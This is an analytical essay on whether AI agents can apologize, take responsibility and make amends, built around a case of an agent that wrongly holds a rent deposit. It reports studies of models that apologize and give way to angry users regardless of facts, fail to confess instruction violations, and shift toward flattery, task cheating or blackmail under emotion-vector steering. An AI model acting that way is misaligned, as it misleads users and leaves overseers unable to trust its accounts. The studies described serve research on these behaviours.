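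Two of their other examples show which parts of a chatbot's account of its mistake can be checked against the transcript. When a user asked a chatbot running Meta's Llama model why it would not link to its sources, it cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse them. When pressed, it wrote that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy and should not have made those claims. This reply names a specific fault, and the transcript confirms that the chatbot made the claims. Google's Gemini described the surgeon in a story as a "tall, lean man", and when the user asked why it had assumed a man, it blamed "a subconscious bias on my part". The transcript confirms that Gemini made the surgeon male but contains no evidence of why.

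Magnus and colleagues say an apology reflects a "moral record" that may be accurate or inaccurate, though the apology itself is neither true nor false. Someone who apologizes without caring about that record comes close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced with indifference to the truth. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots do this, since a user's grievance can prompt an apology whether or not the grievance has any basis.

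*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, September 2026) tested how 14 models respond when a user objects to their answers. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and five small models. Each was given 210 questions asking for facts, explanations or advice in areas such as health, law and history. After each answer, a scripted user objected, whether or not the answer was correct, in terms that ranged from mild ("I don't think that's quite right") to strong ("That's completely false"). Varying the kind and strength of the objection gave 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies.

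| What Alnasser and colleagues measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Replies that contained an explicit apology | 32.7% |
| Replies with an apology that kept the original claim | 58.7% |
| Replies without an apology that kept the original claim | 68.1% |
| Replies with an apology after a mild objection | 22.5% |
| Replies with an apology after a medium objection | 33.1% |
| Replies with an apology after a strong objection | 42.4% |

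An apology was a very weak sign that a model had changed its answer. The models softened, dropped or replaced their claims in about 41% of replies with an apology and about 32% of those without one. After a user doubted its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall, one model replied "You are right!", repeated the date, 1989, and apologized for the error.

An audit of the factual questions found that about 96% of the first answers were correct, so in most of those cases the model was right to keep its answer and should not have apologized. No similar audit covered the explanations and advice. The stronger objections made the same criticism as the mild ones in harsher words and offered no better evidence, yet they drew almost twice as many apologies. This supports the claim that the apologies depend on the complaint rather than on whether the answer was wrong.

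The models varied widely, however. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 kept their claim in more than 85% of the replies in which they apologized, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of the small models gave up their claim more often. These differences did not correspond to how capable the models were, so training choices probably matter. A language model labeled the replies. In a sample of 320, it agreed with a human expert 97% of the time about whether a reply contained an apology, but only 71% of the time about what had happened to the claim, so the figures for kept claims are less certain.

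If the agent in the running case behaved like these models, an angry message from the woman would make the agent more likely to apologize in version C and also in versions A and B, where the hold was justified.

### Reporting one's own errors

A model that apologizes too readily may also have trouble finding its mistakes when asked to look for them. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted an error, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's record of its own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then showed the model the same error, word for word, as if it came from a user, a tool or a stored memory. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject they tested, with 30 problems each, the model was significantly more likely to name and reject the error when it seemed to come from elsewhere, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B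 never named the error in its own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when the error appeared as a stored memory.

The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong one. That may be good enough for arithmetic, but someone harmed by an error needs the speaker to name it. In version C, the company might get a better account by giving the agent its log as an outside document than by asking it to reflect on its reasoning. The company would then have to make sure the agent's message presented the misreading as the agent's own.

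The experiment is limited because the researchers planted the errors, so the models never audited their own mistakes. Most of the models are also fairly old, and a few, including one trained to reason at length, already named most of the errors in their own reasoning.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more direct approach. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, be rewarded for it, and keep whatever it gained from the bad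 behavior.

In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong, and then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, OpenAI reports an average probability of 4.4% that the model broke an instruction and failed to confess. As worded, this seems to be a share of all test cases, not of the violations. If the model broke instructions in a tenth of the cases, it would have failed to confess 44% of its violations.

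OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and its main limitation applies to version C. Almost all the missed confessions occurred when ambiguous instructions confused the model or when it did not realize that it had made a mistake. An agent that misreads an account number would not realize its mistake either. Confession training may reveal shortcuts that a model has some record of taking, but it is much less likely to reveal an unintentional error. An apology also has to reach the person who was wronged, while a confession goes to whoever requests the report.

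Explaining why an error happened is harder still. In Lindsey's main experiment, the researchers told a model that they might insert a "thought" into its internal activity, then asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It was not claiming to notice thoughts at random, since Anthropic's released models reported none in 100 trials without an insertion. When the researchers didn't explain the setup and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the inserted concept. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent the other details they report. The setup is artificial, and Anthropic has since released more capable models. Still, these results give us little reason to believe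 an agent that says it misread the number because a similar one distracted it.

Asking a second model to explain the failure may not help either. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), researchers asked three language models to explain another agent's plainly wrong actions, with 20 cases for each model. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified the actions in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The sample is small and at least two of the models are old, but a company that asked such a model what went wrong in version C might well be told, wrongly, that the hold was prudent.

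### What the agent would need to know in version C

An agent can truthfully acknowledge what it did without introspection. A man who was too drunk to remember last night can learn from witnesses that he broke a window, and admit it without knowing what he was thinking. The AI agent could similarly rely on records, which might show that it checked an account number ending in 4471 when the landlord's ended in 4417.

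| What the agent would admit | Records it would need | What they might leave open |
|---|---|---|
| It used the wrong number | Her order, any document that contained the number, and the exact number it sent to the fraud check | Whether the error was already in the document |
| The wrong number led to the hold | The result of the check, and any reasons the agent recorded before the hold | Whether something else, such as a new payee, would have been enough |
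| The hold made her miss the deadline | The times of the order, the hold and each message to her | Whether she could have paid another way |
| She lost the flat and $150 | Her account or the landlord's | Whether there were other losses that nobody has mentioned |

A summary such as "payment held, suspected fraud" would support none of these admissions. The agent would need the original inputs and the exact request it sent, because different failures can lead to the same hold. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes agents that rely on misleading information from those that lack essential information and those whose tools break down. If a scanner had turned 4417 into 4471 before the agent received the document, "I misread the number" would be false, though somebody might still be at fault for not checking.

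*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes a poker-playing agent that estimated its chances correctly and restated a rule that required it to raise, but then called its hand marginal and did not raise. An agent that held the deposit might similarly have read the number correctly, recorded a clean result from the fraud check, and held the payment anyway. If so, it would have to admit bad judgment, not a misreading.

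Even with a complete log, the company may not be able to tell what caused the hold. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that one cannot tell from a transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. To find the cause, they recommend restoring the agent to a saved state from before the failure, changing only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and letting it continue. In version C, the company would return the agent to the moment before the check, give it the number ending in 4417, and see whether it still held the payment. The company would have to repeat this test several times because the agent may act differently on each run.

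Restoring the saved state is itself difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Runs from the restored state departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. Yet five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another. The saved state had omitted the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched the original runs. A company could therefore rerun its agent five times, get the same result each time, and still be wrong about what had happened. But the test used a fixed program and no language model, and the differences never changed the final score.

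Requiring all this before any acknowledgment would be unreasonable. A bank clerk who finds that he typed 4471 instead of 4417 does not run an experiment before admitting the mistake. If the fraud check flagged the number ending in 4471 and found nothing against the one ending in 4417, the cause is clear enough from the log. A rerun is worthwhile when other things about the payment also looked suspicious, since the agent might then have held the payment even with the right number.

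With the right records, the agent could truthfully write, "You gave me a number ending in 4417. I checked 4471, which was flagged, and held your payment because of it." It should not give a reason for the misreading unless evidence other than its own report supports it. The company could test whether such a message depends on the facts by giving the agent the same angry complaint with the records from each of the three versions. If the agent admits a misreading in all three, it is only responding to her anger.

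## Whether an AI system can take responsibility and feel remorse

With good records, the agent in version C can truthfully write that it checked 4471 instead of 4417. But apologizing also means accepting responsibility, which a printer cannot do even when it correctly displays that it has jammed. The agent might be like the printer, or it might be more like a bank clerk who typed the wrong number and can accept responsibility for it.

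### The conditions of moral responsibility

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives three conditions for holding someone responsible. The person must have controlled the action, intended it, and known what would result and that the result would be harmful. When one of these is missing, we usually excuse the person. A blackmailed clerk did not choose freely, a man who spills coffee because someone bumps into him did not intend to stain the carpet, and a small child does not fully understand harm.

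In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) also requires a capacity to respond to moral reasons. A guard dog that lets go of a burglar when its owner whistles is responding to the whistle, whereas a person who let go might be responding to the fact that the burglar was in pain.

The agent in version C had control in the ordinary sense, because nothing outside it forced it to hold the payment. But it didn't know it had the wrong number, and it didn't intend to misread the number. Taken strictly, Courtenage's conditions excuse the agent, but they would also excuse a careless bank clerk, or the person who wasn't looking where he was going and bumped into the man with the coffee. We usually reject such excuses by saying "You should have known." Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, observes that this reply restores the agency that a plea of ignorance is meant to deny, so that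 we can go on blaming the person.

That reply fits the AI agent only if the agent could have checked the number again and could have seen why it should. It could certainly have checked, but seeing why means responding to a moral reason, in this case that a mistake could make a woman lose her home. A model can easily write a sensible paragraph about that reason, so the paragraph is little evidence that the model responds to it. It would be stronger evidence if the agent took more care over a deposit on a flat than over a magazine subscription without being told to. Even then, it might only have picked up the habit from text in which people do the same.

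### The relationships that apologies repair

Magnus and colleagues argue that apologies are for repairing relationships, and that chatbots cannot take part in this. Someone who apologizes recognizes the victim's moral standing, and someone who accepts the apology treats the wrongdoer as accountable and able to make credible commitments. They quote Hieronymi's claim that the victim "in some way ratifies, or makes real, the offender's change of heart". The apologizer must therefore have a change of heart for the victim to ratify, and must be able to decide to behave differently.

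Smith gives the example of apologizing to his dog for neglecting it. The apology might mean something to Smith even though the dog cannot do what the recipient of an apology normally does. But it does not follow that the dog could apologize to Smith. Likewise, a user may find it meaningful to apologize to a chatbot, but that does not show that the chatbot can apologize to the user.

Their case against chatbots has several premises, and some of them are about the products of 2024 rather than about chatbots as such.

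| Premise | How far it reaches |
|---|---|
| The chatbot forgets the user when the chat ends | Products of the time. Better versions already carried some context over, and designers can add memory |
| It apologizes whenever a user complains | Products of the time. Magnus and colleagues accept that later ones might better track whether they had erred |
| It cannot make plans or cultivate long relationships | Partly the products of the time, since lack of memory is one of the reasons given |
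| If it does better later, this is not because of a change of heart that its apology expressed | Depends on what causes the improvement |
| It has no beliefs or intentions | Any chatbot built on a language model, if the premise is true |
| It cannot feel remorse or genuinely take responsibility | Any such chatbot, in their view, however good its output becomes |

Memory matters less to an apology than it seems to. A man with severe amnesia who knocks over your glass can apologize on the spot, although he will have forgotten you by the evening. A shop's database can record every late delivery for ten years without having a relationship with the customers. Adding memory to a chatbot therefore removes one objection to the idea that it can apologize, but doesn't give it a relationship with its users.

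The premise about a change of heart is more interesting. Suppose the agent apologizes to the woman, and a week later the company's engineers make it compare account numbers digit by digit. The agent then does better, but not because of its apology. Suppose instead that when the agent finds the error, it writes a rule into its own memory, "compare every digit before holding a payment", tells her about the rule, and follows it from then on. In that case the apology describes a rule that governs the agent's later conduct.

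Magnus and colleagues could answer that the agent's rule is only record-keeping and might have no caring behind it. When a man who forgot his mother's birthday sets a yearly reminder, we think well of him because the reminder shows that he cares. This answer is fair, but it relies on the last two premises. The argument from memory and relationships is therefore weak by itself against a well-designed system, and their case depends mostly on the argument from belief, intention and remorse.

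### The parallel with companies

Many philosophers hold companies responsible even though companies do not have human minds. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List uses this parallel to defend the idea that an AI system could be responsible too. List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and that can act on both. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. Companies and AI systems can both meet this definition. List suggests that we can see a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

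One objection is that people build and operate AI systems, so any responsibility must be theirs. List replies that parents do much to shape their children, but we do not normally hold them responsible for what their adult children do. The people behind an AI system are responsible for its conduct only to the extent that they knowingly operated, authorized or designed it. In one way an AI system is more independent than a company, because a company can act only through its members.

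List's conclusion is conditional, however. Being an intentional agent is not enough to be a moral one, and List warns against inferring that something is responsible merely because it would be convenient to have something to hold responsible. If a future system met the conditions for responsibility, it would have standing to apologize for the same reason a company does, which is that the wrong was its own. This gives the woman no reason to think that the agent that held her deposit already has that standing. The parallel with companies is also less helpful about remorse. When Mitsubishi apologized to James Murphy, its executives could at least show emotion in person, but an AI system has no members who could do this for it.

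Courtenage thinks the parallel fails because a machine doesn't control the beliefs and desires on which it bases its choices. Its designers determined them, so the machine is like a person under covert manipulation, whom we would excuse. People design companies too, but a company acts through human members who can choose freely. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä similarly argue that robots cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are engineered. Gudmunsen agrees about most designed systems but allows exceptions, and thinks artificial agents might become autonomous if they evolved rather than being designed.

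It is unclear how well this objection fits language models. Their developers choose the training text and decide which answers to reward, rather than writing each disposition by hand, and the results often surprise them. Courtenage concedes that a sufficiently loose design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. People don't choose their upbringing either. The relevant difference between an upbringing and manipulation may be that an adult can come to question what her parents taught her. If so, we should ask whether an AI system can question and reject the aims it was given. A developer may have good safety reasons for preventing this, but the case for holding the system responsible for anything would then be weaker.

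The objection also depends on what went wrong. The agent in version C had a reasonable aim, to stop fraud, but pursued it carelessly. Nobody gave it a desire to misread numbers. If the company had instead trained it to hold payments on the slightest suspicion, to save money on refunds, the agent would resemble a manipulated person much more closely, and its apology would be irrelevant.

### Doing wrong without being responsible

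Semler's *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) begins with a case in which Tommy destroys Marvin's house. If Tommy is a gust of wind, nobody has done anything wrong, but if Tommy is a human being, he may have acted wrongly and be responsible for it. Semler argues that an agent can act wrongly without being responsible. Semler calls agents that can act wrongly deontic moral agents. Only responsible moral agents, who are moral agents in the full sense, can also be responsible for what they do.

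If the agent in version C were only a deontic moral agent, it could write "I held your payment, and that was wrong", but it could not truthfully accept responsibility. Its message would be an excuse rather than an apology. The excuse would be unusual because the agent would be citing the kind of thing it is, not anything that happened that day.

Semler thinks that AI systems could in principle be responsible moral agents without being conscious. But Semler argues that existing language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning are not moral agents, because they lack moral understanding, responsiveness to moral reasons, and the mental states needed for intentional action.

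Other writers disagree with the first part of this. Gudmunsen holds that many artificial agents already have intentional states, because such states are just states that play the right role. But the disagreement makes little difference to version C, because Gudmunsen also concludes that no artificial agent is yet a moral agent. Gudmunsen argues that moral agency requires both autonomy and responsiveness to moral reasons, and that the usual ways of building a system do not provide the two together. In one of Gudmunsen's examples, a machine that makes moral decisions by deferring to someone else's judgment might respond to the right reasons, but it would not be responsible for its decisions.

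### Blaming a machine

People get angry with machines, and some philosophers think this can be sensible. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask what blaming an AI system would achieve, leaving aside whether it can deserve blame. They go through six things that blame is supposed to do.

| What blame does | Whether it works on an AI system | Whether the system must take part |
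|---|---|---|
| Makes the guilty suffer | Probably not, and Altehenger and Menges doubt that this is valuable anyway | Yes, it must be open to harm |
| Changes the target's behavior | Yes, if engineers build the system to learn from blame | Yes |
| Starts a conversation about the wrong | Yes among people, and perhaps one day with the system | No |
| Protests against the treatment | Yes | No |
| Signals the blamer's values | Yes | No |
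| Adjusts a relationship | Yes, for example when users stop relying on it | No, it need only have let them down |

Altehenger and Menges's main example is a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. A pedestrian who protests is defending her own safety and making her position clear to other people, even if the car registers none of it. They conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other considerations may outweigh it. Blaming someone who is not blameworthy is normally unfair because blame hurts, but they think this objection does not apply to a system that blame cannot hurt. They accept that blaming the system might draw attention away from its designers, and that this is sometimes a good reason not to blame it.

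It is easy to agree with all of this and still deny that the car could apologize.

 

Four of the six functions can work without any response from the target. That is why we can still blame American slaveholders and German Nazis who died long ago, as Altehenger and Menges point out. The dead can be fit targets of blame even though they can't apologize. In version C, the woman might complain to her friends about the agent, warn other customers and stop using it, which would all make sense even if the agent were no more able to apologize than the printer. Altehenger and Menges find it unclear whether systems such as ChatGPT can ask for forgiveness or receive it.

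Changing the target's behavior comes closer to what an apology needs, because the system has to do something. According to Altehenger and Menges, Tigard argues that reinforcement learning might produce systems that adjust their conduct when people blame them, and suggests designing systems that can tell users why they acted as they did. But Tigard says he aims to find general mechanisms for holding diverse objects responsible, and he admits that these differ from the robust responsibility we ascribe to natural moral agents.

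Other people can hold an agent responsible whether or not it cooperates, but only the agent can take responsibility. A father who scolds his two-year-old for throwing food may well get her to stop. If he then coaxes her to say sorry, she is practicing for the apologies she will make when she is older. An AI system that learns from blame might be in her position, though nobody can be sure it will ever become able to take responsibility.

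### Who the "I" is

Even an AI system that could take responsibility could do so only for what it did itself. The agent easily meets this condition if it writes to the woman minutes after the deadline, while it is still working on her order. But she may complain the next morning in a new chat, or a year later, after the company has replaced the model. Whether the system that answers her then has standing to apologize depends on what it refers to when it says "I".

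| What "I" refers to | Standing in a new conversation with the same model | Standing of a successor model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation in which the hold happened | No | No |
| The running copy, meaning the program loaded on particular computers | Only if the same copy happens to answer | No |
| The model version, meaning the trained network wherever it runs | Yes | No |
| The trained character, meaning the personality the developer gives its models | Yes | Yes, if the developer has kept the character |

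The conversation is the closest match for whoever made the mistake, since the misreading happened only there. The same model may have read numbers correctly in thousands of other conversations that afternoon. If the conversation is what made the mistake, a new conversation can't apologize for it, just as a man can't apologize for his identical twin's driving. The new conversation can report the mistake, or deliver the company's apology if the company has authorized it. The company could also resume the old conversation if it kept a copy. But once that conversation ends for good, nothing remains that the woman could hold to any promise it made.

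The running copy of an AI model is the least plausible candidate for taking responsibility. A company may send successive messages in one conversation to different computers, and one computer may serve many customers at once, so standing to apologize would then depend on which machine was free.

If "I" means the model version, it can apologize in a new conversation for what it did in an earlier one, as long as it has the records. But it would then have to answer for what it did in every conversation. Companies similarly answer for what their employees do, but a company can learn of one clerk's mistake and instruct all the others. A trained network that stays the same after its release learns nothing from its conversations unless someone retrains it or gives it a shared memory.

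The idea of a character comes from the way developers train chatbots. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compare the model to an author and the assistant, called Claude in Anthropic's models, to a character the author is writing about. Characters can outlast their authors, as Sherlock Holmes has done, so a successor model could continue the same character. But a burglar in a novel owes the reader nothing, and if the novel libels a real person, we blame the novelist. A real woman lost a flat because of the hold, and if the agent is a character, it seems that the model that wrote it, or the company that trained the model, should answer for her loss.

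Helmreich's account of apology requires the wrongdoer to still exist after the wrong. The conversation is the best candidate for the wrongdoer, but it is unlikely to last that long. The character lasts longest, but it is probably not what did the misreading. Human apologizers rarely have this problem, because the person who broke a window can still be reminded of it a year later.

A company could adopt a rule that every conversation with its AI agent counts as the same party, give each conversation access to the relevant records, and honor any promise made in them. States achieve continuity in roughly this way, and a successor model that apologized for an earlier version would resemble a new prime minister apologizing for an earlier government. But the continuity would come from the company's rules and records, so this would be a better argument for an apology from the company than from the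 agent.

### Whether remorse has to be felt

Smith lists sorrow and guilt among the elements of a full apology. Copilot wrote that it was really sorry about a user's lost $130, and Magnus and colleagues say that it felt nothing. Few people would disagree, but their claim is hard to prove.

We might not need to prove that an AI system feels remorse if functional remorse is enough, meaning a state that affects behavior as remorse does. Björnsson and Hess argued that it is enough for companies. An AI agent with functional remorse might, for example, report its error before the customer complained and take more care in future, because it had judged itself at fault. An agent that only followed a script for angry customers would not have functional remorse.

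The philosopher John Danaher offers a different approach, which he calls ethical behaviorism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like beings that we agree have moral status, we should treat it as having that status too, since behavior is also our evidence about one another. Someone could extend this to remorse and argue that if an agent consistently acts as a remorseful person would, we should accept that it is remorseful.

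Gudmunsen discusses a similar argument about moral agency. The argument is that people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. One objection is that we surely do know that other people are conscious. Another is that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. Gudmunsen responds by limiting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness we don't know about.

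The argument doesn't carry over easily from agency to remorse, because remorse is supposed to feel painful. We could be justified in treating an agent as remorseful and still be wrong about whether it was. The consequences of a mistake also differ. If we wrongly deny that a robot has moral status, we may mistreat it, so it makes sense to be generous in attributing that status. The woman has reason to be less generous in attributing remorse, because if she wrongly believes that the agent is remorseful, she may forgive it, drop her complaint and trust it with her next deposit.

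Behavior is also weaker evidence of remorse in a language model than in a person. A friend's halting voice is evidence because most people can't easily fake it. A model trained on an enormous number of human apologies can produce a remorseful paragraph about anything. Its words should therefore be treated as very weak evidence, and conduct that is unprompted or requires a sacrifice as stronger evidence. By that standard, many current models would fail the behaviorist's own test, since they apologize more when complaints are angrier, even if the complaints are no better justified.

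Semler also raises the possibility that AI systems could become responsible moral agents and still be barred from some roles in the moral community because they lack consciousness. Apologizing for a grave wrong might be one. Nobody needs the agent to suffer when only $150 is at stake, but parents whose child died because of an AI system's mistake might find functional remorse worthless.

### Emotion-like states in language models

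Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) says that models may say they are "sorry when they make a mistake". It summarizes a study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who examined the internal workings of one of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to see what underlies such expressions.

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, including "guilty". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This left one pattern of activity, or vector, for each emotion. The "guilty" vector made the model more likely to produce words such as "guilt", "conscience" and "shame".

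The vectors responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. In two messages that were identical except for the dose, a user wrote that he felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

The vectors also affected what the model did. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and its choices were used to give each activity a score like a chess player's rating. The researchers then added an emotion vector to the model's internal activations while it read about the activities in one half of the list. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influence how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks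 or resorts to blackmail in tests. They call this "functional emotions" and say it does not imply that the model has any subjective experience.

This is evidence that a model's emotional language is more than a surface pattern. If something like the "guilty" vector made an agent own up and take more care, it could be part of functional remorse. But remorse lasts, and the researchers did not find a lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the current or next phrase, whether that emotion belonged to the user, the assistant or someone in a story.

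The researchers then looked for a signal of what a speaker was feeling throughout a conversation. They trained a detector to choose among 15 emotions, including in dialogues where the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model might still track an emotion by using earlier text when needed. An agent's memory file could do something similar, just as a board's agenda can keep directors' attention on a wrong their company committed.

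Some results also suggest that a caring tone is simply the assistant's default. In a set of eight prompts with very different moods, the "loving" vector always became more active just before the assistant replied. One user complained that the last response had been useless, although the prompt contained no earlier response, and the model's reply included "You're right to call that out".

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains why such findings cannot show that a model feels anything. Human writing already contains the relationships among fear, anger, joy and shame, so a model may learn them by predicting text, without having emotions of its own. Showing that a change to an internal pattern changes the output does not refute this, because a model that uses ideas about emotion to predict text will write differently when someone alters those ideas. A novelist who starts thinking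 of her hero as guilty will also write different scenes, without feeling guilty herself. The paper proposes looking for states that track the system's own history and circumstances and cannot be fully explained by human ideas about emotion in the training text.

Testing for remorse would mean checking whether a guilt-like state follows the model's own faults. Researchers could extend the test in which the agent receives the same angry complaint with different records. They would add records in which a different agent had misread the account number, and examine the agent's internal activity. If the state appeared whatever the records showed, it would be a response to the customer's anger or her sad story. If it appeared mainly when the agent itself had been careless, lasted until someone had repaid her, and made the agent check the next account number more thoroughly, there would be good reason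 to credit the agent with functional remorse. These results would not show whether the agent felt anything, because they could all occur without feeling.

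## Whether an AI system can reform and make amends

The agent in version C may well end its message to the woman with "I'll be more careful in future, and I want to make this right," whatever it feels about its mistake. Its feelings are hard to verify, but she can find out whether it reads the next account number correctly and whether the $150 comes back. It is less clear whether the agent itself can bring about either result.

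### How an agent's conduct can change

Training a language model sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. If an agent built on the model behaves differently after an error, the model is probably receiving different text, or someone has changed its weights or the software around it.

| Route | What changes | Who controls it | Whom it helps |
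|---|---|---|---|
| Within the conversation | The model reads the user's correction before each later reply | The user and the agent | This user, until the conversation ends |
| Stored memory | The agent saves a note, and the software shows it to the model in later conversations | The agent may write the note, but the company decides what it can save and for how long | Usually this user only |
| Changed instructions | The company rewrites the agent's standing instructions or adds a check to its software | Mainly the deployer, the company that offers the agent to users | All the deployer's customers |
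| Retraining | The weights | The developer, the company that built the model | Everyone who uses the new version |

If the woman in version C pointed out the error, the agent would probably use the right number for the rest of the conversation. A note in its memory might protect her next month too, but the agent could misread the note just as it misread her order.

Changing the instructions or software would probably do the most good. The deployer could add an ordinary program that compares the number in the order with the number the agent sends to the fraud check, and stops if they differ. The agent itself would still be just as likely to miscopy a number. Retraining might make later models better at copying numbers, but it could take months, and nobody could guarantee that the new model would never misread one.

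### Whose promise it is

Whether the agent can keep the promise "This won't happen again" depends on what "this" covers. It can try to avoid misreading her next payment that afternoon. It can avoid the error next month only if the company keeps the agent's memory, and it can do nothing about errors that other copies make with other customers. Only the deployer or the developer can keep a promise that covers every customer.

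A promise can be an agent's own even if the agent needs help to keep it. A man who promises to stop driving drunk, and gives his sister his car keys every Friday, has still made the promise himself. A receptionist who says that the plumber will come by noon is only passing on the plumber's promise. The difference is that what the man does affects whether he keeps his promise.

By this test, the agent could make some small promises of its own, such as "I'll read the number back to you before I hold another payment today." It could also report the error to the company and tell her so. But if it promises that future versions will be more accurate, it is in the receptionist's position. If the company has not authorized that promise, nobody has promised her anything. Even if a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, as Magnus and colleagues argue, an accompanying promise can be real if the company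 commits to keeping it.

### Act, Assess, Apologize

Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023), in *AI apology*, designed an agent that changes its behavior as part of apologizing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. Their framework repeats three steps:

1. **Act.** The agent takes an action according to its current priorities.
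2. **Assess.** It observes whether the user is upset. If so, it looks for a harm on its list that began when she became upset, and if it finds one, it blames itself.
3. **Apologize.** It acknowledges the harm, explains what it did to cause it, and says what it will avoid in future. It also gives avoiding that harm a higher priority, and then goes back to acting.

Harland and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a living room laid out as a grid. The robot had to collect some rubbish and return home, preferably without leaving a table out of place or running over a cat's tail. It gained 50 points for finishing and lost 1 for each step and 50 for each harm. In both room layouts tested, the robot had to cause one harm or the other to collect the rubbish, so the best route depended on which harm the user minded.

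The robot practiced for 4,000 rounds under eight settings of its priorities before it met a user, and it learned nothing after that. Apologizing only raised the score it had to reach on a goal before it could stop prioritizing that goal, which switched it to behavior it had already learned.

In the second layout, when the user minded only about the cat, the robot stopped running over the cat's tail from six of the eight starting settings. It had run over the tail every time before, and now it displaced the table every time instead.

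In the same layout, when the user minded about both the table and the cat's tail, the robot protected the table but ran over the tail in every round. It apologized 800 times in 800 rounds, almost always for the right reason. The apologies were at least honest, because the robot was programmed to say, when it apologized again for the same harm, that it could not improve further. In the first layout, the robot often protected the table by not finishing its task. With half the starting settings, the share of rounds it finished fell by 70 percentage points after it apologized for moving the table. Harland and colleagues think giving up the task is desirable when the harm is serious enough. But a payment agent that promised never to hold an honest payment could similarly keep its promise by not holding any payments.

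The framework partly answers the complaint that a chatbot's later improvement has nothing to do with its apology, because here the apology describes a change the agent is making. However, the designers had to list the possible harms and train the alternatives in advance. The simulated user was upset only by those harms, and the robot could see exactly when she was upset. A real customer may be angry about a justified hold, and an agent that treated this anger as evidence of its own fault would become less willing to stop fraud.

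The framework therefore suits disagreements about priorities better than it suits mistakes. In version A, the agent could learn to respect a customer's preference to hear about a suspicious payment before the agent holds it. In version C, the agent already gave priority to checking the right number but failed to do so.

*AI Apology*, a later review by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), distinguishes between expressing a resolve to improve, proposing a repair, and following through on both. In its example, a waiter called Taylor checks a phone while carrying coffee and spills the coffee on a customer's book. Within a few seconds, Taylor can promise to put the phone away and offer to replace the book, but the customer has to wait to see whether Taylor does either.

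### Apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether language models follow through, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The researchers scored it in penalty points, so lower numbers are better. These are the penalties in the standard version:

| | The other agent cooperates | The other agent defects |
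|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 each | 10 for you, 0 for the other |
| **You defect** | 0 for you, 10 for the other | 6 each |

You get a lower penalty by defecting, whatever the other agent does. But if you both defect, you each get 6 penalty points, instead of the 2 you would each get if you both cooperated. Two other versions raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8, and one of these also raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5.

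The researchers told the agents what had happened in the round they might apologize for, which the agents had not played themselves. Each agent then decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and politeness. After seeing each other's decisions, both agents chose whether to cooperate in a final round.

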